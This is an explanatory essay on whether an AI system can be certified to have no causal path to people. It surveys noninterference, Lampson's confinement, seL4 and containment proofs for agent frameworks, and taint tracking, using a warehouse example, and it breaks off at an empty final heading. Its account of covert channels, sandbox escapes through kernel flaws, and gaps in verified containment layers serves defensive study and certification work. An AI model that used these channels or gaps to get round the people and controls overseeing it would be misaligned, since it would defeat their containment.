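# Can anyone certify that an AI system has no causal path to human beings?

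## What "no causal path to human beings" means

The study of information flow, a branch of computer security, examines whether events in one part of a system can affect what somebody sees in another part. The field grew out of military computing in the 1970s and 1980s, when people with different security clearances began to share machines. Its practitioners prove theorems about systems, track data through programs and look for hidden channels. An operator of an artificial intelligence (AI) system could use the same methods to try to show that the system affects no human being.

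Some of the operators with a use for that claim run models in sandboxes, which are isolated test environments that limit what a program can reach. They would like to say that nothing the model does during a test can affect anyone outside, but people run tests to read the results, and that is a causal path. Others deploy models that deal only with machines. Such a model reads sensor data and sends a number to a controller, and it never communicates with a customer or an employee.

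Operators of machine-to-machine systems also have a legal and financial reason to describe them this way. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and to mark synthetic content as such. The European Commission's FAQ *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* describes two exemptions. Systems that work solely in the background or through machine-to-machine communication are exempt from the duty to inform, and outputs intended only for other machines, which process them automatically "without any exposure to humans", are exempt from the duty to mark. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover.

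Neither exemption requires the absence of a causal path, so a model can qualify for both and still affect people, for example by causing a technician to be called out at night. The duty to inform applies only to a direct, two-way exchange with a person, and the marking exemption depends on where the provider intends the output to go. Foreseeability also matters. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), incidental or unforeseeable downstream use in the Union should not by itself subject a foreign provider to these duties if it never marketed its system there.

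Computer scientists have come closer to a guarantee about effects. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) prove that the software layer between an AI agent and the outside world lets through only actions that comply with a stated policy, whatever the model outputs. They assume that all the model's outside effects pass through this layer, a condition they call effect exclusivity. Their theorem covers compliance with a policy and doesn't mention people. An operator who wanted a guarantee about people would have to write a policy that leaves no route to a person, and then justify the assumption of effect exclusivity.

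### A warehouse and three readings of the claim

Suppose a model controls the cooling in a refrigerated warehouse by sending a setting, high or normal, to a controller. The controller applies the setting and logs it. A maintenance program, which a different contractor installed years earlier, reads the log and alerts a technician when it finds two high settings, because heavy use wears out the compressors. The model has no email account, screen or telephone line. Does it have a causal path to a human being?

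An operator might mean only that the system has no permitted channel to a person, so its policy (the list of flows its owners allow) includes none from the model to a human. An auditor can check this by reading configuration files. If the warehouse's policy names the controller as the model's only recipient, the claim is true whether or not there is an alert.

This reading depends too much on the wording of the policy. Gligor's (1993) *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, written for the US government's National Computer Security Center, illustrates this with two programs on one machine. Under a policy of strict separation, neither program may send the other anything, and any route between them is a covert channel, meaning a way to pass information that breaks the system's policy. Under a policy that allows messages in one direction, some of those same routes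 become authorised communication, even though the machine has not changed. So an operator who adopts the strictest policy, and can truthfully say that no channel to people is permitted, may have more covert channels than a competitor with a laxer policy. Gligor adds that rewriting the policy cannot eliminate the problem, since some covert channels exist under any policy of this kind.

A more demanding operator would claim that no channel from the model to a person exceeds a stated capacity in bits per second. Suppose the maintenance program reads the log once a day at a fixed hour and either sends an alert or does not. The technician then receives at most one bit a day by that route, so the warehouse meets any limit above that rate.

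The third possible meaning is the literal one, that nothing the model does makes any difference to anything that any person observes. The warehouse clearly fails this test, because with other settings there would have been no alert. Most people who hear "no causal path" will take it literally, so an operator who can show only an empty list of permitted channels, or a low capacity, ought to say that instead.

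### Noninterference

The literal reading can be stated precisely for a machine that one can describe completely. In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer published this precise form as noninterference, which means that removing one party's actions would change nothing another party observes. *Computer security theory of noninterference*, a short account by SRI, the research institute whose laboratory developed the theory, calls these parties "domains". One domain is noninterfering with another if none of its actions can influence what the other sees afterwards.

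McLean, in *Security Models and Information Flow*, restates the 1982 definition as an equation. Let I be a history of inputs to the system, from everyone who uses it, and let out(u, I) be what the system shows to user u after that history. Let purge(I) be the same history with the inputs of the forbidden party deleted and everything else left in order. The system is noninterfering if, for every possible history I,

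out(u, I) = out(u, purge(I)).

With the model as the forbidden party and the technician as u, the equation means that the technician observes the same thing after any sequence of inputs as after that sequence with the model's actions deleted. Ryan, in *Mathematical Models of Computer Security*, compares this to the usual way of showing that a function does not depend on one of its variables, which is to vary that variable and check that the function's value does not change.

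The warehouse example gives a machine small enough to analyze by hand. Its state is the number of high settings in the log, capped at two. The model has two actions, and the technician has one, checking a screen, which doesn't change the state.

| High settings in the log | Model sends "high" | Model sends "normal" | Technician checks the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | count becomes 1 | count stays at 0 | screen shows "all clear" |
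| 1 | count becomes 2 | count stays at 1 | screen shows "all clear" |
| 2 | count stays at 2 | count stays at 2 | screen shows "alert" |

*Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) describes the observer's action as an experiment. The technician checks the screen to find out whether somebody else has been active, and the machine is secure if no such experiment can reveal this.

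If the model sends "high" once, the count is 1 and the screen shows "all clear". Deleting that action leaves an empty history with a count of 0, and the screen still shows "all clear", so the two sides agree. In a longer history, the model sends "high", the technician checks, and the model sends "high" again. The count is now 2, so the technician's next check brings up "alert". Purging this history removes both of the model's actions but keeps the technician's earlier check. The count then stays at 0 and the next check brings up "all clear", so the two sides differ and the property fails.

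Noninterference fails if the equation fails for even one history, so proving it means covering every history, and histories can be arbitrarily long. A tester who tried each of the model's two commands once and looked at the screen would have found nothing wrong with this warehouse. If the maintenance program ignored the log and sent its alerts on a fixed schedule, the equation would hold for every history. It would still hold if the operator swapped in a more capable model, because it already covers every sequence of commands that any model could send. Moon and Varshney make their result independent of the model's character in the same way, by letting the model return any action.

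The 1982 definition assumes that the machine is deterministic, so that a given history always leads to the same output. Randomness in the controller or the maintenance program violates this assumption, but randomness inside the model doesn't, because the model's commands count as inputs. For nondeterministic machines, later researchers weakened the requirement to say, roughly, that whatever the observer sees must remain *possible* when the other party's inputs change. McLean gives the example of a terminal that prints either a secret input or a random string. It satisfies the weaker condition because any string could have come up by chance, but it plainly leaks. A technician's screen that sometimes showed the true state of the log and sometimes a random message would pass for the same reason, though anyone who watched it for a month could tell when the model was running the cooling hard.

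### The choice of baseline

Deleting a model's actions removes less than deleting the model itself. McLean finds that the 1982 definition assumes, among other things, that the system contains its programs from the start and that inputs are only data for those programs. Purdue University's *Noninterference*, a set of lecture slides on the same definition, lists related assumptions: the initial state holds nothing sensitive, information enters only through commands, and it leaves only through outputs.

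So both sides of the equation describe a warehouse with a model in it. On both sides, the computer draws power while idle and somebody pays the bill. A night manager who knows that an AI runs the cooling may check the thermometer more often than before, or may stop checking it. Noninterference doesn't count these effects on people, because they are the same whether or not the model sends commands. The part of the power bill that varies with the model's activity is an effect of its actions, so the equation covers it if the description of the machine includes the bill among its outputs.

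McLean proposes treating programs as inputs too, in order to handle systems such as key generators that produce secrets from public data. Applied here, the proposal would change the baseline. Installing the model would become one more action in the history, the purge would delete it, and the comparison would be with a warehouse where nobody ever installed a model. Hardly any deployed system could pass, because whoever bought it knows it exists. So if "no causal path to human beings" refers to the model's existence, the claim is almost always false. The version worth examining is about what the model does once it is installed.

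Even that version requires deciding what happens when the model sends no command. In the table above, a missing command leaves the count unchanged. A real controller that stops receiving commands might hold the last setting, fall back on a thermostat or raise a fault alarm. If it raises an alarm, deleting the model's actions summons the technician, so the equation fails even for a model that sent only "normal" all week. One can avoid this odd result by comparing any two sequences of the model's commands and excluding the case where it sends none. Either comparison is defensible, but readers can't tell which one the signer checked unless the certificate names its baseline.

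### Influence and secrecy

Goguen and Meseguer's definition comes from work on secrecy, where the usual concern is that a "low" user without clearance will learn something from a "high" user who handles classified material. In the warehouse, the concern is that the model, an untrusted source, will affect the technician, a protected observer, even though the model may hold no confidential information. In computer security, this is a problem of integrity, the protection of things from improper modification.

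The classic treatment is MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the US Air Force whose model is named after its author, Biba. The model assigns an integrity level to every program and every piece of data. In the strictest version, a program may read only data at its own level or higher, and may write only to data at its own level or lower. MITRE calls these rules the "dual" of the secrecy rules, which let a program read downward and write upward. It follows as a short theorem that information can travel from one object to another through a series of permitted reads and writes only if the last object's level is no higher than the first's.

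If the model has a low level and the technician a high one, the model may write its setting only to a low-level object, and the controller may read that object only if the controller is also low-level. For the same reason, the log, the maintenance program and the alert must be low-level, so the technician may not read the alert. If the operator instead gives the controller a high level because it drives heavy machinery, the controller may not read the model's setting, and the model serves no purpose.

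MITRE separates direct threats to integrity from indirect ones, comparing the first to attacking a person with a knife and the second to hiding poison in their food. The warehouse alert is an indirect threat, though not a malicious one, and blocking such threats requires knowing both where a piece of information originated and the path it took. But the theorem covers only the reads and writes that somebody has listed. Gligor therefore holds that covert channels matter to any secrecy or integrity model that sets boundaries against information flow. In the guide's example, a user with a low integrity level signals through a covert channel to malicious code hidden in a cheque-printing program, and the company pays people it should not.

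The receiving program in that example has to cooperate with the sender, but an alert can affect a technician who isn't cooperating and decodes nothing. Habits from secrecy analysis can therefore mislead here. Ryan observes that noninterference is really about the absence of causal flows. An encrypted channel violates it because changing the text that goes in changes the scrambled text that comes out, even if a strong cipher ensures that an eavesdropper learns nothing. Someone guarding secrets would call this a false alarm and want an exception in the definition, but the alarm is correct for someone who wants to show that a model influences nobody. A technician who finds the log full of unreadable characters will still make a phone call, despite having learned nothing about the cooling.

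Correlation can also occur without causation. McLean describes a system that must copy each entry to a secret audit file before it writes the entry to a public file. The two files always match, but the secret file has no influence on the public one. A breach requires a causal dependency as well as a statistical one. In the warehouse, a hot afternoon might lead the model to choose high cooling and also lead the staff to take longer breaks. The logged settings would then predict the breaks very well, even with no causal path from the settings to the breaks. An auditor who has only records of past behaviour cannot tell this case from a real channel. The auditor could tell them apart by changing the settings while holding the weather fixed, or by reasoning from the machine's design.

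### Lampson's confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, published nine years before noninterference was defined, Lampson (1973) asked how to run a program so that it can pass information only to its caller. Lampson imagined a customer who gives private data to a service written by someone else and fears that it will leak the data to the service's owner. The service could leave the data in a file for the owner to collect, or encode a few bits in the amount of its bill. If the operating system stops two programs from opening a file at the same time, the service could open and close a file in a pattern, which the owner's program could read bit by bit by trying to open the same file. The service could also alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use while the owner's program detected the changes in the machine's speed.

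Lampson sorted such leaks into three categories. Storage channels use anything that the confined program can write and an unconfined program can later read. Legitimate channels are outputs the program is supposed to have, such as the bill, with something extra encoded in them. Covert channels are those "not intended for information transfer at all", such as the load on the machine. The warehouse has examples of all three. The log is a storage channel, and the invoice for the model's computing time is a legitimate channel. If the model shares a server with the page where staff look up their shifts, the page's slowness at busy moments is a covert channel. Later writers, including Gligor, use "covert channel" more broadly, for any channel that breaks the policy, and this is now the standard meaning.

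Lampson set a series of rules to prevent these leaks. A confined program must keep no memory from one call to the next. If it meets that condition, *total isolation*, which forbids it to call any other program, is enough to prevent leaks. Lampson considered this rule quite impractical, because even routine requests to the operating system count as calls and can leak. It is certainly impractical for a model whose only task is to send a setting to a controller.

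The rule of *transitivity* is more lenient. A confined program may call another program, but if the customer does not trust that program, it must be confined too. In the warehouse, the controller and the maintenance program each need either a good reason for trust or a confinement of their own. *Masking* deals with the legitimate and covert channels by letting the caller, not the confined program, determine everything that goes into them. Lampson compared this to a purchase order, in which the buyer states the price in advance and the vendor may refuse the job. The operating system must enforce the caller's specification, if necessary by slowing the program down or making pointless disk requests so that the load matches it. Where that takes too many resources, Lampson allowed some leakage at a bounded rate.

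Masking, which was proposed nine years before the noninterference equation, meets that equation's requirement one channel at a time. If the warehouse operator fixes the model's power budget, its invoice and the number of messages it sends per hour, those quantities are the same whatever the model does, and nobody can learn anything from them or react to them. The method works only for channels the operator has thought of, and Lampson doubted that there is a rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. Masking also cannot be applied to the cooling setting, because an operator who fixed that in advance would not need the model.

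Lampson's problem also differs from the claim about human beings because its rules let the confined program send any information to its caller. The caller is the customer, and the data belonged to the customer to begin with. In the warehouse, the caller is a company, and someone there reads the monthly report on cooling costs. Even perfect confinement in Lampson's sense would leave the program a channel to that person.

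## The case that a proof can certify isolation

An operator can prove something about a model's effects without proving anything about the model itself. The model's commands reach the world through ordinary software, which researchers have been proving theorems about for decades. If that software blocks or ignores every command that could affect a person, the model influences nobody through it, however clever or deceptive the model is.

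Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, reach a similar position from the engineering of aircraft and nuclear plants. Engineers in those fields certify a critical component only when they understand almost completely what it does and why, and nobody understands a trained neural network that well. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore trust the AI component as little as possible and surround it with "guards", simpler components that engineers can build and certify conventionally. In one of their examples, an unmanned aircraft is safe as long as it stays inside a set block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can detect when the aircraft is leaving, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back, so a certifier can concentrate on those two systems rather than the AI.

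Testing can't replace this kind of argument. If a system has run for n hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours is only about even. Commercial aircraft must keep catastrophic failures to about one in a billion hours, and showing that by testing alone would take around 115,000 years. "No causal path" is a stricter requirement still, because it allows no exceptions.

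### Unwinding

Since nobody can check every history, Goguen and Meseguer showed in a second paper how to "unwind" noninterference into conditions on single steps. Rushby's 1992 method first groups the machine's states by what the observer sees, then sets three conditions, which the table applies to two versions of the warehouse. In the original version, two states look alike if the technician's screen shows the same message. In the altered version, the maintenance program ignores the log and sends an alert every thirtieth day, so two states look alike if the date is the same.

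| Condition | What it requires | Original warehouse | Alerts every thirtieth day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output consistency | States that look alike give the technician the same screen | Holds: counts of 0 and 1 both show "all clear" | Holds: the screen depends only on the date |
| Step consistency | States that look alike still look alike after the same action in both | Fails: "high" turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 2, which show different screens | Holds: no action makes the date depend on the count |
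| Local respect | The model's action leaves a state that looks the same as the one before | Fails: "high" at a count of 1 brings up the alert | Holds: the model changes only the count |

Rushby proves by induction on the length of the history that these conditions are enough. Applied to the warehouse, the proof compares two copies that start in the same state. One receives the full history, and the other receives the history without the model's actions. When the technician checks the screen or midnight passes, both copies take the same step, and step consistency keeps them looking alike to the technician. When the model acts, only the first copy takes a step, and local respect guarantees that the technician can't see the difference. The copies therefore still look alike at the end, and output consistency ensures that the technician gets the same screen from both.

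No regrouping of the states makes the original warehouse meet the conditions. Local respect requires a count of 0 to look like 1 and a count of 1 to look like 2, so all three states have to look alike. Output consistency then fails because only one of them shows the alert. The original warehouse is therefore insecure, since Rushby also shows that every secure machine meets the conditions under some grouping, provided that permitted influence is transitive (if A may influence B and B may influence C, then A may influence C). For the altered warehouse, the proof requires checking only four kinds of action: two commands, a glance at the screen and the passing of midnight.

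### The seL4 kernel

A real computer has too many states for a table, but the same method works on the core of an operating system. The 2013 paper *seL4*, by Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, gives an information-flow proof for a microkernel, the small central program that shares out memory and processor time and carries messages between other programs. The seL4 kernel can divide a machine into partitions, and its configuration sets which partitions may send information to which others. The proof shows that the contents of a partition can depend only on the partitions allowed to influence it and on the scheduler, which gives each partition its turn. It covers the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code, whereas earlier proofs of this kind covered only hand-written models of kernels.

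Murray and colleagues assumed that every program running on the kernel is malicious, colludes with the others, and knows the kernel's code and configuration. These programs may run any instructions and make any request. An AI model would be another such program, so the theorem already covers it. If the warehouse ran its model in one partition and the page where staff look up their shifts in another, with no permitted flow between them, the model could not change that page.

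The team used a slightly different baseline from the 1982 definition. Their kernel follows a fixed schedule, so every partition can work out how many turns the others have had, and deleting those turns would make no sense. Instead, they compare two runs of the same length in which the forbidden partition holds different contents. This is the comparison between two sequences of commands, and it includes no case in which the model sends nothing.

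The team checked the unwinding conditions on an abstract description of the kernel, then carried the result over to the C code by refinement, which means showing that the code does only what the description allows. Refinement can fail to preserve information-flow properties. If the description leaves a choice open, such as which block of memory to hand out, the code might base that choice on another partition's secrets. The team therefore had to remove every open choice that a program could observe. That took about 23 of the project's 51 person-months, spread over 21 months, and the information-flow proof ran to 27,756 lines. The work also built on an earlier proof that the kernel meets its specification, which had taken about 25 person-years.

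The work exposed channels that surprised people who had spent years on seL4. For example, the kernel deletes an object when the last reference to it disappears, so a program that gives up its own reference may be able to detect whether another partition still holds one. The team closed this channel by requiring that a spare copy of every reference that crosses a partition boundary be kept where no program can reach it, so that no program ever gives up the last one. They closed another by switching off all interrupts except the timer's, so software has to check devices repeatedly for new events.

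These requirements are part of the proof's trusted base, meaning everything that must work as assumed for the proof to apply to the real system. The initial configuration, the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and 450 lines of assembly code must also be correct. Devices must not use direct memory access, which lets them read and write memory without going through the processor. Murray and colleagues give an example of how such an assumption could fail. If someone moved the kernel to a chip with extra registers (small stores inside the processor) and forgot to clear them between partitions, programs in different partitions could use them to communicate. The proof might still go through, because the kernel never reads those registers.

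Some of these assumptions have since been proved. Klein, Andronick and colleagues report a proof that the kernel's binary code correctly implements its C code, so users no longer have to trust the compiler. In similar commercial work, *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) announced a formally verified component that keeps virtual machines apart on some servers at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. AWS lists confidentiality and integrity among the properties it has proved. *Deep dive into the AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, a tutorial at the PLDI conference, describes the confidentiality result as a "noninterference-style property" relative to a definition of an observer. To use such a result, an operator would have to check that the defined observer sees at least as much as the people in question do.

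Two of seL4's exclusions matter for the warehouse. The proof leaves out the fine timing of the hardware, and it assumes that partitions don't communicate through external devices. The model's route to the technician runs through such a device, the cooling controller. So seL4 could guarantee that the model has no hidden route through the computer, but that guarantee wouldn't cover the route through the machinery.

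### Automated proofs

Few operators can spend 51 person-months on a proof. *Nickel* (Sigurbjarnarson, Nelson and colleagues) reduces the labour by handing the unwinding conditions to Z3, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be satisfied. The developer writes down the permitted flows, a precise description of each operation, and a proposal for which states look the same to each part of the system. Z3 then searches for a single step that breaks one of the conditions. If it finds one, it returns the operation and the states involved as a counterexample. A bad proposal can't produce a false proof, because any proposal that passes the checks is enough to show that the operations, as described, allow only the permitted flows.

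The team used this tool to build NiStar, an operating system kernel with 46 operations. Its statement of permitted flows is 26 lines long. Several researchers took about six months to write the kernel, and one author specified and verified it in six weeks. The final check ran for 72 minutes.

They also applied the tool to ARINC 653, an industry standard for aircraft operating systems, which divides a computer into partitions and defines 14 operations for communication between them. When they formalised the standard's pseudocode, the checks failed and exposed all three covert channels that other researchers had already found. Some operations lacked a permission check, some returned error codes that revealed another partition's state, and some drew identifiers from a shared sequence. Verification succeeded once the channels were fixed. The exercise took a week of one author's time and eight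 seconds of computer time.

Even the shared sequence of task numbers is a channel. Suppose one program creates task 3, and then a second program, which is forbidden to communicate with the first, creates some tasks of its own. When the first program creates its next task, it can work out from the new number how many tasks the second one created. The warehouse would have the same channel if one counter numbered both the model's log entries and the staff's repair requests. A worker would only see a different number on a form, but this effect would violate noninterference, and a human auditor would probably overlook it.

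Nickel handles only deterministic systems on a single processor, and it can't find channels, such as timing, that the description of the operations leaves out. The policy, Z3, the checking software and the kernel's start-up code are all trusted to be correct. Descriptions can also be wrong. While building a small kernel modelled on an earlier verified one, Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues noticed that the original's description treated loading a program file as doing nothing, although the code allocated memory and used up part of a quota. They changed the design of their own kernel so that the description and the code agreed.

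### Containment verification

The kernel proofs establish which programs can affect which others. But AI agents are meant to act on the world, and an operator usually wants to permit some actions and forbid others. Moon and Varshney therefore verify the agent framework, the software that receives the model's chosen action and carries it out. They write the proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and represent the model as a procedure with no body. This gives the checker no information about what the procedure returns, so it accepts the proof only if the result holds for every possible action.

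The policy is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′) on each step, where s is the state before the step, a is the action the model chose, e is what the framework then does to the outside world, and s′ is the state afterwards. If the framework rejects an action, e is an event with no effect. The theorem has two premises. First, an abstract version of the framework must satisfy the policy at every step, for every sequence of actions. Second, the real framework must refine the abstract one, which means that the two start in matching states, every real step corresponds to an abstract step with the same action and a matching event, and the real step complies with the policy whenever the abstract step does. It follows that every step of the real framework complies, whatever chooses the actions. The proof takes any run of the real framework and builds the matching abstract run one step at a time. Each abstract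 step complies by the first premise, so the corresponding real step complies by the second.

A well-chosen policy can ensure noninterference, even though compliance with a policy concerns a single run and noninterference compares two. Suppose we add a containment layer to the original warehouse that passes on "high" only when the log contains no high setting, and otherwise silently drops the command. The count can then reach 1 but never 2, so the technician's screen always shows "all clear". The two remaining states look the same, all three unwinding conditions hold, and the model has no influence on the screen.

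This limits the warehouse to one period of high cooling until somebody clears the log. Whoever writes the policy also has to know that the maintenance program exists and that its threshold is two. The layer has to drop rejected commands silently, because emailing the operator about each one would open a new path to a person.

Moon and Varshney tested their method on PocketFlow, a minimal framework for building agents. The model can choose among four types of action. The policy lets it read files only inside a designated folder, call only approved tools, and take a limited number of steps. Language models wrote the specifications and proofs, and Dafny checked them. The four test runs covered two agents, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents. Dafny accepted the final proof for every path through the framework, taking between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds per path. Moon and Varshney then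 compiled the verified code to Python and fed it both permitted and forbidden actions. The compiled code recorded only the permitted ones.

The narrow interface accounts for much of this success. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that if a framework lets the model run arbitrary commands on the computer, the guarantee is no stronger than whatever limits those commands. The warehouse is an unusually favourable case, with only two possible commands. For a coding agent with a command line, a proof that it issues only "run this command" actions would be worth very little. The method also doesn't assess what permitted text may persuade a reader to do.

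### How a verified system can still fail

Moon and Varshney identify three sources of failure. The refinement proof may be wrong, in which case Dafny rejects it. A real effect may bypass the interface they modelled. The policy may also fail to capture what its author meant, in which case the framework still enforces it exactly as written.

They found a defective policy in their own experiment. The language model that wrote the specifications used a template with fields for files read and tools called. The document-retrieving agent does neither, and the action that needed control was its retrieval of documents from an approved list. Without the agent's code, the language model used the tool field for documents, which produced a meaningful condition. Given the code, it left that field empty because the agent calls no tools. The safety condition that every tool call must be on the approved list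 was then true only because there were no tool calls, and the specification did not restrict which documents the agent could retrieve.

This specification passed every check, including three tests designed to catch bad specifications. One test removes essential parts of the proof and another adds a plausible error, and verification must fail in both cases. It did fail, because the tests examined a different part of the proof from the empty condition. Dafny then verified the whole specification. Moon and Varshney suggest a further test to confirm that the list in each safety condition can contain something.

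A certificate about people is especially open to this mistake. An operator might prove that every message from the model to a person is on an approved list. If the specification doesn't record the technician's alert as a message from the model, it never records any such messages, and the theorem is true whatever is on the list. Anyone relying on a proof of this kind should ask for an action that the policy blocks. If nobody can produce one, the theorem may be true only because it applies to nothing.

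### Does the assumption of effect exclusivity undermine the proof?

The most serious objection to containment verification is that it assumes the hard part, that nothing gets around the verified layer. Moon and Varshney list many things that could make effect exclusivity false, including direct access to files or the network, flaws in Python or the operating system, and hardware faults. They recommend putting an ordinary sandbox beneath the verified layer, but engineers have audited that sandbox, not proved it correct. They mention Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that let a program gain unauthorized privileges and went unnoticed for nearly a decade before its disclosure in April 2026. The trusted base also includes the software that turns the model's raw output into one of the permitted actions, and this software handles whatever text the model produces.

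Moon and Varshney reply that this gap doesn't grow as models become more capable, because it is a mismatch between a specification and a piece of deterministic code. Engineers can look for the mismatch and repair it. Training a model to behave well doesn't offer the same assurance, since a more capable model may be better at hiding that the training has failed.

They are right that the number of holes doesn't depend on the model, but the risk does, because a stronger model is more likely to find one. A weak model running on a system with the Copy Fail flaw would probably have stayed inside its sandbox for years, and its operator would have taken this as evidence that effect exclusivity held. A stronger model might have found the flaw within a day. So one model's record of good behaviour is poor evidence about the next. Still, once engineers close a hole, it stays closed for every later model,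 which is an advantage over methods that have to be repeated for each new one.

Engineers can also replace some of the assumption with proof. An operator could run the containment layer inside a seL4 partition that has a single permitted route out. The kernel's theorem would then rule out many of the software bypasses that Moon and Varshney have to assume are absent. The model itself would be difficult to run inside such a partition, because large models run on graphics processors that rely on direct memory access, which the seL4 proof excludes. But the model could run on a separate machine whose only cable leads to a small gateway computer, and the gateway could run the verified kernel and the containment layer. The rest of the assumption would concern hardware, timing and cabling, and an inspector can at least look at the cabling.

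For a model with two commands, this would be a strong argument that nothing bypasses the layer, but Bloomfield and Rushby set limits on how far such arguments extend. A guard for a self-driving car has to recognise pedestrians, which may require AI, and then the guard is no easier to certify than the system it monitors. They consider it infeasible to guard an artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that can match people at most tasks. A guard that had to decide whether each command would eventually affect a person would face the same difficulty as the car's guard, because it would need accurate information about who reads what. Bloomfield and Rushby advise simplifying difficult environments, for example by giving an automated shuttle bus its own track. In the warehouse, this would mean disconnecting the maintenance program from the log.

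If nobody does that, the technician can still be alerted, even if effect exclusivity holds. Both "high" settings pass through the verified layer, as the policy permits, and a program outside the boundary reacts to them. The alert requires no flaw or cunning, and even the simplest thermostat could cause it. Moon and Varshney are right here that capability makes no difference, but the certificate can be true while a person is on the way to the warehouse. To prevent this, whoever writes the policy has to know where each permitted output goes after it leaves the boundary.

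## The case for tracking data through every system it reaches

An operator who can't list in advance where a model's output goes could instead label the output and look for the label elsewhere. Security engineers call this taint tracking. A tracker labels data from a chosen source and anything a program computes from that data. It then checks for the label at each sink, a point where data leaves the tracked system, such as a message to a person. If the tracker never loses a label, and the cooling model's label never reaches a message to a person, the model has influenced nobody through the systems the tracker covers.

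Tracking requires less foresight than a containment policy, whose author has to know about the maintenance program and its threshold in advance. A tracker running inside that program would find the model's label on the alert even if no one had known about either.

### How labels combine

Most data has several sources, so a tracker needs a rule for combining their labels. Usually the labels form a lattice, an ordered set in which any two labels have a join, the lowest label above both. Combined data gets the join of its sources' labels. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes several lattices for AI agents. The simplest one for integrity has two labels, trusted and untrusted, and their join is untrusted. In a richer one, a label is the set of parties who could have written the data, and the join is the union of the sets. For confidentiality,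 a label can be the set of people allowed to read the data. The join is then the intersection, because only someone allowed to read both sources may read a text that combines them.

Tracking the set of possible writers for each piece of data suits the warehouse. Suppose the controller logs each setting next to a thermometer reading, and the contractor chose the threshold for alerts.

| Data | Computed from | Label |
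|---|---|---|
| Cooling setting | The model's output | {model} |
| Log entry | The setting and the thermometer reading | {model, thermometer} |
| Decision to send an alert | The log entries and the contractor's threshold | {model, thermometer, contractor} |
| Alert to the technician | That decision | {model, thermometer, contractor} |

Joining these sets never removes a member, so "model" would stay in the label through ten systems, provided that each applies the rule. A policy at the sink can refuse any message whose label contains "model". Unlike MITRE's strict integrity rules, a tracker lets a high-level controller read the setting, then labels the controller's output accordingly.

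The label on the alert means the model could have influenced it. The label would be the same even if the thermometer alone had triggered the alert that day.

### Influence without copying

The alert is a fixed sentence, such as "Inspect compressor 2", and contains nothing from the log. The model's settings determined only whether the program sent it. This is an implicit flow, in which data affects the outcome by determining which branch a program takes. In an explicit flow, the program copies data or computes something from it. A tracker that follows only explicit flows would find no label on the alert, so it would miss the most important route in the warehouse.

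Trackers can handle many implicit flows by labelling the branch itself. While a program is inside an "if", everything it does takes on the label of the condition. The maintenance program sends its alert inside "if there are two high settings", so the alert gets the model's label after all.

This fix fails when the information lies in a branch that the program skips. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, trace the problem to work by Fenton in the 1970s and show that it still affects software for AI agents. Here is a version for the warehouse, in which only the setting starts with a label:

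```
quiet = true
alert = true
if setting is "high":   quiet = false
if quiet:               alert = false
if alert:               message the technician
```

| Line | When the setting is "high" | When the setting is "normal" |
|---|---|---|
| if setting is "high" | Taken: quiet becomes false and gets the model's label | Skipped: quiet stays true, with no label |
| if quiet | Skipped: alert stays true, with no label | Taken: alert becomes false, with no label |
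| if alert | Taken: the message goes out with no label | Skipped: no message |

The technician gets a message exactly when the model chose "high", yet the variable that triggers the message, alert, never carries a label. In the "high" run, alert is still true because the program skipped "alert = false". A purely dynamic tracker labels values as the program assigns them, so it adds no label when an assignment is skipped.

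One repair is to analyse the program before it runs and label every variable that either branch could change, which requires code that somebody can analyse. The other is to halt the program whenever it is about to change an unlabelled variable inside a labelled branch. The "high" run then stops at the first "if", before sending any message. But the program now halts only when the setting is "high", so anyone who notices the halt can infer the setting. A technician may also have to restart it.

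### Why trackers mark nearly everything

A language model has no readable branches to show which parts of its input shaped its answer, so Costa and colleagues combine the labels on everything in the model's context and apply the result to each response. This is safe, but it causes what researchers call label creep, in which one document's label spreads to every later response in the conversation and to whatever those responses affect.

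In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated label creep in groups of AI agents that share a task. They marked some of the task's tool calls (requests to outside programs) as sensitive. Any agent that received marked information kept the mark from then on. The researchers measured the fraction of all tool calls that introduced a mark or were made by an agent that already carried one.

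Marks spread less when agents could contact each other directly, because fewer messages passed through intermediaries. Across nine layouts, the correlation between connection density and the spread of marks was −0.96. Splitting the work among more agents also reduced the spread, as did giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents. But in the best-connected layouts, the number of links to monitor grew with the square of the number of agents. Even an ideal layout, with direct links exactly where the task needed them, produced a good deal of marking. Gregory and colleagues conclude that design alone can't prevent label creep, and that operators will also need ways to remove labels deliberately. Their simulation contained no language models, so it measures how far marks spread under the conservative rule, not how often real influence spreads.

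Label checks can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. AgentDojo is a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks such as handling email and bank payments while attackers plant instructions in the data the agents read. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, built an agent that plans all its steps before it uses any tool. It completed 53% of the AgentDojo tasks without label checks and 29% with them. Most of the tasks it could no longer complete required acting on outside information, which the checks treat as untrusted.

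Over-marking is the safer error for a certificate of isolation, because it can lead an operator to withhold a true certificate but can't produce a false one. However, it makes the tracker much less useful. If nearly every message in the building carries the model's label, the label doesn't help the operator find which connections to cut.

### CaMeL and FIDES

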